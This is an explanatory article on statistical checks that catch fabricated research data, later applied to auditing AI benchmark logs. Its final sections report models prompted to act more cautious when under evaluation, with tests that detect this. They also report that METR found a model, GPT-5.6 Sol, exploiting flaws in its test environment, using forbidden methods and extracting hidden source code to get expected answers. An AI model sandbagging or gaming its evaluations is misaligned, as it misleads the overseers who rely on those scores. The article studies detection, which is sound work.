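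Evidence on whether Benford's law detects fabrication is mixed. Crone cites studies in medicine, accounting and biology in which it separated fabricated papers from genuine ones. But experiments by Diekmann and by Burns suggest that people can invent numbers that follow it. In *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen (2016) left the law out of their planned overall test because they expected little from it.

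### Means and standard deviations that cannot occur

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers devised, checks by arithmetic alone whether a reported mean is possible. The sum of N whole numbers is a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/N. If 25 people rate something from 1 to 7, their mean rating can be 3.44 (86/25) or 3.48 (87/25), but not 3.46. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a made-up mean has a 75% chance of failing. With 80 people the chance is 20%, and with 100 or more it is zero.

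Averaging over several questions weakens the test in the same way. If each of the 25 people answers four questions and the paper reports the mean of all the answers, N is effectively 100 and every two-decimal mean is possible.

A GRIM failure shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a misstated sample size, a typing error or the false assumption that all answers were whole numbers. For example, someone at a pizza buffet may report eating three and a half slices. The position of the failures can help identify the cause. Several impossible means in one column of a table suggest a wrong group size, while several in one row suggest that some people skipped that question. GRIM revealed many impossible means in a series of papers on pizza buffets from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, and analysis of the raw data then showed misstated sample sizes and miscalculated values.

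Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology papers and could apply the test to 71. About half of those 71 contained at least one impossible mean, and more than a fifth contained several.

GRIMMER, by Anaya, extends the idea to standard deviations. For whole numbers, the sum of their squares must also be a whole number, and it follows from the reported figures:

sum of squares = (N − 1) × SD² + N × mean²

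Suppose 20 people give whole-number ratings with a reported mean of 3.50 and standard deviation of 1.03. The ratings add up to 70, and allowing for rounding, their squares would have to add up to 265. A whole number and its square are either both even or both odd, so if the ratings have an even total, their squares must too, and 265 is odd. A standard deviation of 1.03 is therefore impossible here, although 1.00 and 1.05 are possible. According to Crone, GRIMMER, a test for impossible standard deviations, is generally unsuitable for groups with fewer than 5 or more than 99 people.

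### GRIM on a benchmark with 198 questions

AI benchmarks seem well suited to GRIM because many of them mark each answer right or wrong. On a benchmark with 198 questions, a model that answers 138 correctly scores 69.7%, and one more correct answer raises the score to 70.2%, so a single run cannot produce a score of 70.0%. A single run can produce only 199 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, so the test would catch about 80% of scores picked at random.

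But evaluators often average several runs, and five runs can average exactly 70.0%, with 693 correct answers out of 990 in total. The table shows how quickly the check weakens.

| How the evaluator obtained the score | Smallest step | Is 70.0% possible? | Impossible one-decimal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, right or wrong | 1/198 | No | 80% |
| One run with half points | 1/396 | No | 60% |
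| Average of three runs | 1/594 | Yes (416 of 594, rounded) | 41% |
| Average of five runs | 1/990 | Yes (693 of 990) | 1% |
| One run with tenths of a point | 1/1,980 | Yes (1,386 of 1,980) | None |
| One run, eight questions dropped | 1/190 | Yes (133 of 190) | 81% |

Dropped questions cause a different problem from averaging and partial credit, because the reader may not know how many questions were scored. If the reader knows that the evaluator left out exactly eight, perhaps because the model timed out on them, the check is still strict. Otherwise the reader has to allow for several values of N, and each one makes more scores possible.

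Once N reaches 1,000, the possible percentages are at most 0.1 points apart, so GRIM cannot rule out any percentage reported to one decimal place. For percentages reported to two decimal places, the limit is 10,000.

If a score is impossible, the evaluator did not obtain it in the way described. There are many innocent explanations, and most are easy to confirm by asking how many runs and questions went into the score. A possible score is not evidence of honesty, because a forger can choose a number of correct answers and divide by 198.

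The same arithmetic makes last-digit tests misleading for such scores. Every one-run score between 65% and 75% on this benchmark ends in 2 or 7, so a table of genuine results would look heavily manipulated.

Readers can also check a reported standard error when answers are marked right or wrong, because it can be calculated from the score and the number of questions. For 139 correct answers out of 198, the usual formula gives about 3.3 percentage points. If the reported figure is 1.2, the evaluator either used a different method or made a mistake. This check could help an editor recognise an invented table in a machine-learning paper, unless the forger had done the same calculation.

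### Recomputed p-values

A similar check works for significance tests. A psychology paper might report "t(28) = 2.20, p = 0.01", where 2.20 is the test statistic and 28 its degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. Those two numbers determine the p-value, which should be about 0.036. Statcheck, a program by Nuijten and Epskamp, finds such results in a paper's text and recalculates each p-value. It can only read results in American Psychological Association format, and it misses those that appear only in tables.

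Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 30,000 psychology papers and found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of them. Because these errors are so common, a single inconsistency is weak evidence of fraud.

The program also makes mistakes. Its developers checked over 1,000 results by hand and reported that the program was right about more than 95% of them. But only 5% of those results were inconsistent, so a program that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate. Schmidt, a critic, reanalysed the data and estimated that about 60% of the program's flags were correct and that it caught about half of the inconsistent results.

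### Treatment groups that are too similar or too different

Carlisle's method tests a randomised medical trial using only its summary table. Chance alone decides which patients enter which group, so differences in age or weight before treatment should produce p-values that spread evenly between 0 and 1. Carlisle calculates a p-value for each baseline variable from the reported means and standard deviations, then combines them into one for the trial. Groups that are too different might mean that someone tampered with the allocation, while p-values close to 1 show groups that are very similar, perhaps because a forger did not realise how much randomised groups differ by chance. The baseline data of Yoshitaka Fujii, an anaesthetist who fabricated trials, had too many p-values close to 1.

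One way to combine p-values when looking for excessive similarity is

X = −2 × sum of ln(1 − p)

If k variables are independent and the groups differ only by chance, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Suppose a trial reports four baseline variables with p-values of 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. None is remarkable alone, but X is 26.1, and chance would produce a value at least that high in only about 1 in 1,000 trials.

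Proschan and Shaw objected that this result depends on the four variables being independent. If the variables were height, weight and two quantities calculated from them, a chance balance in body size could make all four p-values high. If the correlation were perfect, the four would count as one, and the probability would be about 0.05 instead of 0.001. Readers usually cannot tell how strong the correlations are, because papers report averages for each variable separately.

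Another objection is that rounding can distort the p-values. If two groups of 50 patients each have a reported mean age of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, the p-value calculated from these figures is 1, as if the groups matched perfectly. But the true means could be almost a year apart, and the true p-value could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 1. Carlisle therefore simulates the values that rounding could have hidden. For each variable, his program then uses whichever of several p-values is closest to 0.5, and so least suspicious.

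The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’* reports that Carlisle's 2017 screen of 5,087 published trials covered 72,261 means and found extreme p-values in more than 80 trials. The most famous trial to attract attention this way was PREDIMED, which tested Mediterranean diets. *The New England Journal of Medicine* investigated trials with a combined p-value below 0.01, and PREDIMED's was below 10⁻²¹. The journal retracted the paper, but Carlisle considers it the only case up to then in which false data he had detected did not result from deceit.

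### What the spreadsheets added

Carlisle found false data in 44% of the submissions with individual patient data and 2% of those without, but his choice of which spreadsheets to request inflated the gap. A comparison over time avoids part of this problem because the journal began routinely requesting spreadsheets from some countries in March 2019.

| | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
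| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| With individual patient data | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| Combined baseline p-value below 0.01 | 17 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| False data found | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |

The summary tables of the later submissions were no more suspicious than those of the earlier ones, but Carlisle found false data in the later submissions about seven times as often. The most plausible reason is therefore his access to the row-level data. However, he was not blinded, and he may have searched harder as he learned what to look for.

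He searched the spreadsheets for repeated sequences, long runs of one value and uneven last digits. He sometimes deleted everything before the decimal point, since a forger who copies a column and changes the whole numbers may leave the decimals unchanged. He then shuffled the values by computer to estimate how often such patterns would arise by chance.

Carlisle judged only three trials fatally flawed without seeing a spreadsheet. One contained data copied from another publication. In the second, 21 of the 23 reported p-values were wrong. The third reported 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 patients without nausea, and all the numerators were even. If the rates were independent, this would happen by chance about once in four billion trials.

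Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reanalysed 209 of the later submissions. The journal had classed 35 of them as bad enough to justify retraction, and it had patient data for all 35. Bramley and colleagues looked for features that would identify these trials without patient data. All 35 were single-centre trials and they tended to have fewer authors, but neither feature was distinctive enough to be of much use. The analysis relies on the same investigations as Carlisle's figures, so it does not independently confirm them. It does show how little an outside reader can do after publication, because 175 of the 209 manuscripts offered no access to their data.

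*Anaesthesia* later expanded its requests, asking for patient data and analysis code for every randomised trial it sent to reviewers between June 2023 and February 2024, as *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes.

### Near-identical interviews

Three of the trials Carlisle examined were by the same authors and included some of the same patients, but with a different age, height or weight recorded in each trial. He noticed this only when he opened the spreadsheets side by side. A search for exact copies would have missed these patients, so an analyst also has to look for near-duplicates.

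Kuriakose and Robbins developed a search for near-duplicate interviews in opinion surveys in *Don't get duped* (2016). An interviewer who wants to avoid work can copy a completed interview and change a few answers. The copy keeps the real relations between questions, so it passes checks of correlations and digits. Their method compares each respondent with all the others and finds the one who gave the most identical answers. If too many respondents have a match on nearly every question, the method flags the survey.

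Researchers applied a test for falsification to 1,008 national surveys, conducted over 35 years with more than 1.2 million respondents, and concluded that nearly one in five contained substantial falsification. *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) lists the projects involved, including some of the most widely used in the social sciences, such as the Afrobarometer and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys.

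Pew Research Center (2016) replied that honest respondents can also give nearly identical answers. It found many near matches among American Mormons asked about religion, and among Republicans and among Democrats asked about election issues. These genuine surveys exceeded the threshold because the respondents had a lot in common. Pew had an interest in the outcome, since the method had flagged some of its own surveys, but a simple calculation supports its argument.

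Suppose 1,000 people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and an analyst looks for pairs who agree on at least 85. There are 499,500 pairs. If the questions are independent, the number of matching pairs depends heavily on how evenly people split on each question.

| Split of opinion on each question | Chance that two people agree | Expected matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | Practically none |
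| 80–20 | 68% | About 40 |
| 90–10 | 82% | About 130,000 |

In the last case, almost everyone has a near-double even though nobody has cheated. A short questionnaire has a similar effect. With only 20 questions and evenly split opinion, about 640 pairs of respondents would agree on at least 17 answers. Real answers are also correlated, which makes matches even more common. For example, someone who prays daily probably also attends services.

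Robbins defended the method in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), arguing that near matches are suspicious, as exact duplicates are. That is reasonable for long questionnaires on which people disagree, but no single threshold suits every survey, so the figure of one in five is not a reliable estimate of fraud. The location of the matches would be better evidence. If nearly all of them came from two interviewers in a district where other interviewers' respondents gave varied answers, shared opinions would be an unlikely explanation.

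Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, who evaluated the method for Pew, recommend examining a survey's technical data, such as interview times, together with the answers. An interviewer who copied 20 interviews would also have to invent a believable time for each. Duplicate documents in training corpora pose similar difficulties because many honest websites carry the same text.

### Asking researchers to fabricate results

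Famous cases are a poor guide to how often a check works, because people remember the successes. For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues instead asked psychologists to invent results for an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Participants in the real experiment estimated four quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, after seeing either a low or a high number.

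Hartgerink and colleagues had 39 researchers each invent 32 means and standard deviations for an anchoring experiment. The invented results had to show an effect of anchoring but no difference between men and women. The researchers could earn a $30 gift card, with $50 more for the three whose fabrications were hardest to detect. Hartgerink and colleagues then compared the invented results with those from 36 laboratories that had run the experiment as part of a large replication project.

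One check is whether standard deviations are too similar. Like means, standard deviations vary by chance, with a standard error of about SD/√(2n) in a group of n people. In one paper by the psychologist Dirk Smeesters, three groups of 15 had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. The standard error for groups of that size is about 4.6, and the three would be this close by chance only about 1% of the time. Blattman reported on his blog that Simonsohn used such evidence to uncover two cases of fraud from published means and standard deviations alone.

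The table shows how some of the checks performed. Flags are at the 1% level, and an area under the curve of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Check | Area under the curve | Fabricated sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many large p-values for sex differences | 0.50 | 12 | 6 |
| Standard deviations too similar, compared within each condition | 0.83 | 9 | 0 |
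| Standard deviations too similar, all compared together | 0.54 | 39 | 36 |
| Planned combination of checks | 0.58 | 19 | 16 |
| Size of the anchoring effect | 0.73–0.76 | – | – |

The check for large p-values applied the excessive-balance formula above to only the nonsignificant results. It did no better than guessing, even though excessive balance had been central to known cases such as Fujii's. The researchers in this test saw the p-values change in a spreadsheet as they typed, which may have kept them from making the groups too similar.

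The two rows on standard deviations differ only in which standard deviations the test assumes should be equal. The first version assumes they all should be, which is absurd for quantities as different as the height of a mountain and the number of babies born in a day. It flagged every dataset, genuine or not. The second version compares only the standard deviations of similar quantities. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the 39 fabrications. Hartgerink and colleagues adopted it only after seeing the first version fail, so it needs a test on new data.

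The fabricated results were detectable mostly because their effects were too large. The median anchoring effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.89 in the fabricated results and 0.66 in the real ones. Eleven researchers said they had used a random number generator, and their results were harder to distinguish from real ones, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.55 to 0.64, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the other fabricators. This comparison is weak because the groups were small and the researchers chose their own methods.

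The second study was the Stroop experiment mentioned in the previous section. Twenty-eight researchers invented a mean and a standard deviation for each participant's reaction times, and Hartgerink and colleagues compared these with 21 real datasets. Digit tests did no better than chance at telling invented data from real data, whereas tests based on correlations, effect sizes and the similarity of standard deviations ranged from fairly good to excellent. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against automatic screening and recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic. Doing so loses the main advantage of these checks, which is that they need no comparison data.

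### Testing the tools on retracted papers

Crone tested several tools on published papers instead of data that volunteers had made up. He started with 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, and matched them with 366 other papers, mostly from the same journals and years and on similar subjects. Some papers lacked the figures needed for some of the tools.

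| Measure | Retracted papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Papers with too many large p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Means that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation pairs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| p-values with a minor error, according to statcheck | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| p-values with an error that changed the conclusion | 0.9% | 1.8% |

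Only effect size separated the two groups. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, and 0.95 is very large for psychology. When Crone compared individual retracted papers with their own matches, 19 of 36 had significantly larger effects. He did not run the same test on honest papers, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Many of the retracted papers may also reflect the habits of Diederik Stapel, who invented data for 55 publications. If colleagues became suspicious because the effects were large, frauds with modest effects would be missing from the sample.

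The retracted papers contained fewer inconsistent p-values than the others. Crone suggests that forgers take extra care to avoid attention. A simpler explanation may be that someone who invents a spreadsheet and analyses it with ordinary software will report means, standard deviations and p-values that follow correctly from the invented rows. GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck can catch summary figures that someone made up directly, but not invented data that were analysed correctly.

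Crone's GRIM and GRIMMER results are less certain than the rest because papers seldom stated how many people were in each group. He estimated group sizes by dividing the total number of participants by the number of groups and rounding down. A wrong estimate can hide an impossible mean or make a genuine one look impossible. With 25 people per group, a wrong estimate would make about three in four genuine means fail. Since 98% passed, either most of his estimates were right or many groups were too large for the test to detect much.

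## Item-by-item logs of AI evaluations

Invented data can produce flawless summary figures, so an auditor needs the individual rows. In an AI evaluation, these rows are in the log, the file where the testing software records what happened on each item. Every run produces a log, but leaderboards reduce it to a single score and discard the rest, as Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*.

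### What a log holds

Formats differ, but a full log has roughly the following fields. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and the grader is the person or program that marks the answers.

| Field | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Item and exact prompt | Every item appears once per run, with the wording of the published benchmark |
| Answer | Long answers do not recur word for word in another model's log |
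| Score | The item scores add up to the reported total, and the pattern of passes and failures is believable |
| Grader | Grading the same answers again gives nearly the same scores |
| Run | Repeated runs agree about as often as they do for similar models |
| Time | Longer answers took longer, and the run fits between its start and its end |
| Tokens | The count matches the stored text and the provider's bill |

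A forger can pass most of these checks individually, but passing several together takes more care. Suppose a log contains 500 answers of 2,000 tokens each, and the evaluator claims to have run them one after another in an hour. The model would have had to write about 280 tokens a second. An auditor can test that speed by sending the model a few requests. If the model is slower, the log may still be genuine, because the evaluator may have sent many requests in parallel and described the procedure badly. A genuine token count may also exceed the length of the stored text, because some providers charge for reasoning that they do not show.

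Strange scores often come from faulty software. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own testing code. For one model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the code could extract only 44% of the answers and marked the rest wrong. Another part of the code was supposed to relabel the answer options, but on two benchmarks the altered questions never reached the scoring program. A separate check in the code had reported failure rates of 0.2% and 1.8%. Neither fault was visible in the reported scores. An auditor could have found both by reading the exact prompts and raw answers, so these are worth keeping even when nobody suspects fraud.

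### Failing easy items and passing hard ones

The score column allows a more demanding check if the auditor knows how difficult each item is. Item response theory predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In the two-parameter model, a test-taker with ability θ passes an item with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. Software estimates both from the answers of many test-takers.

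Suppose a test has five items, all with discrimination 1, and with difficulties −2.9, −2.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.7. A model with ability 0 should pass them 95%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 15% of the time, for an average of three passes. The table shows three models that each passed three items. When all items have the same discrimination, the ability estimate depends only on the number of passes, so all three get an estimate of 0.

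| | Item 1 (95%) | Item 2 (90%) | Item 3 (60%) | Item 4 (40%) | Item 5 (15%) | Probability of this pattern | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 26% | 0.8 |
| Model B | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | 1.9% | −1.4 |
| Model C | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | 0.018% | −5.5 |

The last column is a person-fit statistic, a measure of how improbable a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given their estimated ability. To compute it, the analyst adds up ln P for every item passed and ln(1 − P) for every item failed. The sum is the log-likelihood, l. Then

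l_z = (l − expected l)/(standard deviation of l)

In this example, l should average about −2.29, with a standard deviation of 1.14. Model C's l is −8.62, so its l_z is −5.5. Failing the two easiest items explains about three-quarters of the shortfall, and passing the hardest item explains most of the rest. A leaderboard would show 60% for all three models.

Model B got a fairly low value from a single slip on an easy item, so five items are far too few in practice. Another difficulty is that analysts often compare l_z with a standard normal distribution. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains why this is wrong when the ability comes from the same answers. The estimate adapts to the answers and makes them look more ordinary, so l_z varies less than it should and the test flags too few test-takers. The corrected variance of l is

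Var(l) − (ΣP′w)²/I

where w is ln(P/(1 − P)), P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability, and I measures how much information the items give about ability. In the five-item example the correction is negligible, because the easy and hard items nearly cancel out in the sum. It can be large on a benchmark that the model mostly passes. If equal numbers of items had pass probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 70%, the standard deviation would shrink by 60%, and an l_z of −0.8 would really be −2.0.

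### Catching teachers who cheat

Person-fit statistics come from the study of exams, where a pupil who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have had help. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers who had changed or supplied answers in Chicago's public schools. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 and combined two kinds of evidence. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year followed by a fall the next. The second was a suspicious pattern in the class's answers: many pupils giving the same improbable block of answers, too much agreement across the class, strong agreement on just a few questions, or pupils doing worse on easy questions and better on hard ones than others with the same total score.

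In honest classes, strange answers and large swings in scores should have little to do with each other. This held for most classes, but large swings suddenly became much more common among those with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that it occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year. Few other methods can estimate the share affected without identifying any culprits. This one requires two signs of manipulation that are almost unrelated in honest data.

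The method was much worse at catching individual classes. Jacob and Levitt altered genuine answer sheets by computer and counted how often the method detected the change. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the change 4% of the time. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, it did so less than 60% of the time, or 34% if the corrections were scattered. Test scores vary so much from year to year that a modest increase is hard to detect.

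In 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt choose classes for a supervised retest, described in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Of the 117 classes retested, 76 were under suspicion and the others were controls. Pupils normally gain about 15 points a year on the scale in the table.

| Group of classes | Average change in reading score at the retest |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 |
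| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | −6.8 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | Slight rise |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | −2.3 |

The control classes' scores barely changed on the retest, so the drops in other classes are unlikely to be due to pupils trying less hard on a test that did not count. Of the four measures of suspicious answers, failing easy questions while passing hard ones was by far the best predictor of a drop. The suspected classes chosen for the retest were extreme cases, so the results support the method's accuracy for such cases but provide little evidence about how many moderate cheaters it missed.

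An auditor of AI evaluations can often run such a retest cheaply by sending the same items to the same model again, unless the provider has withdrawn or changed the model.

### Three tests on 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied person-fit to language models. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks (5,255 items in total) and fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. "Ability" here means doing what the benchmark rewards, so a high-ability model refuses often on a benchmark of harmful requests.

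An exam may have thousands of test-takers, but 192 models are few for estimating the properties of thousands of items. On one benchmark, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half of the models kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, which raised the share kept to 68%. l_z does not account for the remaining uncertainty, because it treats the item properties as known.

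They then described three tests for someone who can query a model but not inspect its internals. Each test needs more reference data than the one before it.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | Difficulty and discrimination of each item | A model that changes its behaviour on some items |
| Ability shift | The same, plus an earlier ability estimate for this model | A model that changes its behaviour on all items, or a replacement with a different ability |
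| Response fingerprint | Stored answers from the genuine model | A replacement with the same ability |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit with 196 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. A system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, told the model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They call this behavior "sandbagging", which usually means underperforming on purpose. Here it means that the model helps less than it normally would, which raises its safety score. The experiment therefore imitates a model that looks safer in tests than in use, rather than one that hides what it can do.

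The instruction applied either to every request (uniform), only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered). Each version came in three wordings: a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive. Person-fit flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower. Ten per cent of 171 genuine models fell below that value, which fixed the false-alarm rate at 10%. (In a standard normal distribution, the lowest 10% lie below −1.28, so a threshold from a textbook would have missed more.)

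| Runs flagged by person-fit | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit detected at least 80% of the selective cases under every wording, but with so few runs, a result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%. A flag is also far from proof, because if only a few models in a hundred behaved this way, a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce more wrong flags than right ones.

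It missed most uniform cases because a model that becomes more cautious everywhere looks like a genuine model with a higher ability. Such a model still refuses the requests that most models refuse, along with many that they don't. Its pattern of refusals fits a genuine model, but its estimated ability rises by a median of 1.69. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of passing from 50% to 84%.

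The ability-shift test checks for this movement by estimating the model's ability from 40 items and comparing the result with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including every one under the plain and persona wordings that person-fit had missed. At least one of the two tests flagged 94 to 97% of runs in each of the three groups. Using both tests this way must give a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, since it keeps all of person-fit's false alarms and may add others. The ability-shift test also requires an earlier estimate based on honest answers. If the model was already behaving cautiously when it was first tested, there is no shift to detect.

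### Recognising a model by its answers

Ability alone can distinguish most models. A 40-item test separated all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models on at least one benchmark. Of those 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company. But even in these pairs, the two models' answers scored differently on a median of 1,052 items across the eight benchmarks. The fingerprint test uses these differences. It compares a service's answers to a fixed set of items with stored answers from known models and picks the closest match.

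Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again from 16 services, with 500 items each, and matched 13 of 14 distinct models correctly. Answers from two other catalogue entries agreed with each other more closely than either entry's answers agreed with its own repeat. Both names probably led to the same model, and if so, it was correct that the procedure did not separate them.

An honest service does not give exactly the same answers every time, so the auditor must know how much disagreement is normal. On a benchmark whose grader sorts answers into classes, a median of 2.8% of a service's scores changed between collections. On TruthfulQA, whose grader applies a cut-off to a similarity score, the median was 25%, presumably because small changes in wording can push an answer across the cut-off.

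In the most striking single result, one service's TruthfulQA answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of items, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected 2.0% from resampling. They conclude that the model behind the name had changed. This is plausible, but the strength of the evidence depends on the 2.0% estimate being right. A rate of 33.6% would be much less remarkable compared with the median of 25% for the same benchmark.

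The main limitation is that all the misbehaviour came from simple prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to misbehave might be harder to catch, and that their experiments don't show whether the tests would detect a model trained to evade them. The targeted version was also a favourable case for person-fit, because it made a model excel in the category where it had been weakest.

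A forger who writes a false log can pass a person-fit test even more easily. The item properties are public, so the forger can choose an ability, compute P for each item and draw passes and failures with those probabilities, which produces a pattern that fits the statistical model by construction. The fingerprint test should still detect the forgery, because the drawn answers would not match the AI model's real ones. On items that the AI model passes 80% of the time, independently drawn scores would disagree with genuine stored ones about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A forger who copied the stored answers would pass the fingerprint test too, so an auditor has a reason to keep some reference answers private.

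### Which model does a service run?

A log can record answers accurately but misidentify the model that gave them. Many evaluators reach models through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns text, and the provider can substitute a version that costs less to run under the same name. Sometimes neither the evaluator nor the reader knows about the substitution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have the same origin. They use a statistic named the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

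MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be as similar as two from the same set, and the result should be close to zero.

The test had a median sensitivity of 77.4% across a range of alterations, with an average of only 10 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of them differed from Meta's released versions. A provider may have compressed the model, added a watermark or trained it further without intending to deceive anyone. Even so, a benchmark score from one of those 11 services might not be a score for the model named in the log.

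*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the same approach much weaker against subtler substitutions. When the service ran a smaller model at reduced numerical precision, a common way to save computing costs, sensitivity stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity was also about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from a substitute. The paper also reports large discrepancies between honest providers' copies of the same model, because the providers run it with different software. The auditor therefore needs to know how much honest services differ, as a trial sponsor does with honest hospitals.

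A related test compares the meaning of answers instead of their exact text. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how similar answers are within one set and between the two sets, and compute how much these two collections of similarities differ. Then they pool the answers and repeatedly divide them at random into two new sets, redoing the calculation each time. The p-value is the share of all divisions, including the original one, that give a difference at least as large as the original difference.

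The test does not assume any particular distribution, but Rauba and colleagues warn that a large p-value means only that the test detected no change in meaning. Two models that express the same content in different words could pass. That is acceptable for an auditor checking whether users get equivalent advice, but not for one trying to identify which model produced a log.

An auditor could use tests of this kind to compare the answers stored in a log with fresh answers from the model named in the log. The settings would have to match, because a different system prompt can change the answers as much as a different model can.

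### An audit of saved runs

Degtiarev and colleagues reused logs to find faults in MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. Its designers had removed questions that models could answer without seeing the image. Degtiarev and colleagues took the logs of three models, ran the same models again without the images, and compared the two runs question by question.

On 303 questions (20.2%), the three models were on average exactly as accurate without the image as with it. Some of these ties will occur by chance, so 20.2% can't be taken as the share of questions that don't need images. To estimate how many ties to expect by chance, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the results of the image-free runs among the questions 999 times, using the same shuffle for all three models. This preserved each model's accuracy and the tendency of models to fail together, and broke only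 the link between the two runs of a question. The shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of questions on average, 3.2 percentage points below the real data, and no shuffle produced as many ties as the real data (p = 0.001, the smallest value 999 shuffles can give).

The same precaution would help with many checks on logs, because it replaces a guess about what chance would produce with a calculation from the data. It also made the result steadier. When one model at a time was left out, the raw share of ties varied by 14.2 points across the remaining groups, and the excess by only 4.6. Even so, the cause of the excess cannot be determined from its size alone. On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both times, so the image may have been necessary and the question too hard. All three answered correctly without the image on only 26 questions.

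Another check found 134 questions on which all readable answers agreed with each other but not with the official answer, which may be wrong. An earlier version of the software had found only 12, because it had replaced some of the models' answers with the official ones. Degtiarev and colleagues had fabricated data by accident, which made the benchmark look better than it was.

The method stopped working on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes-or-no questions. The software looks for option letters, so it could not read the answers without a language model as grader. Even with one, ranking the questions by how much the image helped did not separate the questions that the benchmark's designers had labelled as image-dependent from the rest (an area under the curve of 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5). The excess of ties, 5.4 points, was still highly significant. A permutation test can show that a pattern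 is not due to chance even when the pattern no longer measures what the analyst intended.

### When the tested model cheats

A model can also manipulate its own evaluation, whereas someone else might be responsible for the false records in the cases above. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. The model often exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

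METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert and fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat.

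| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
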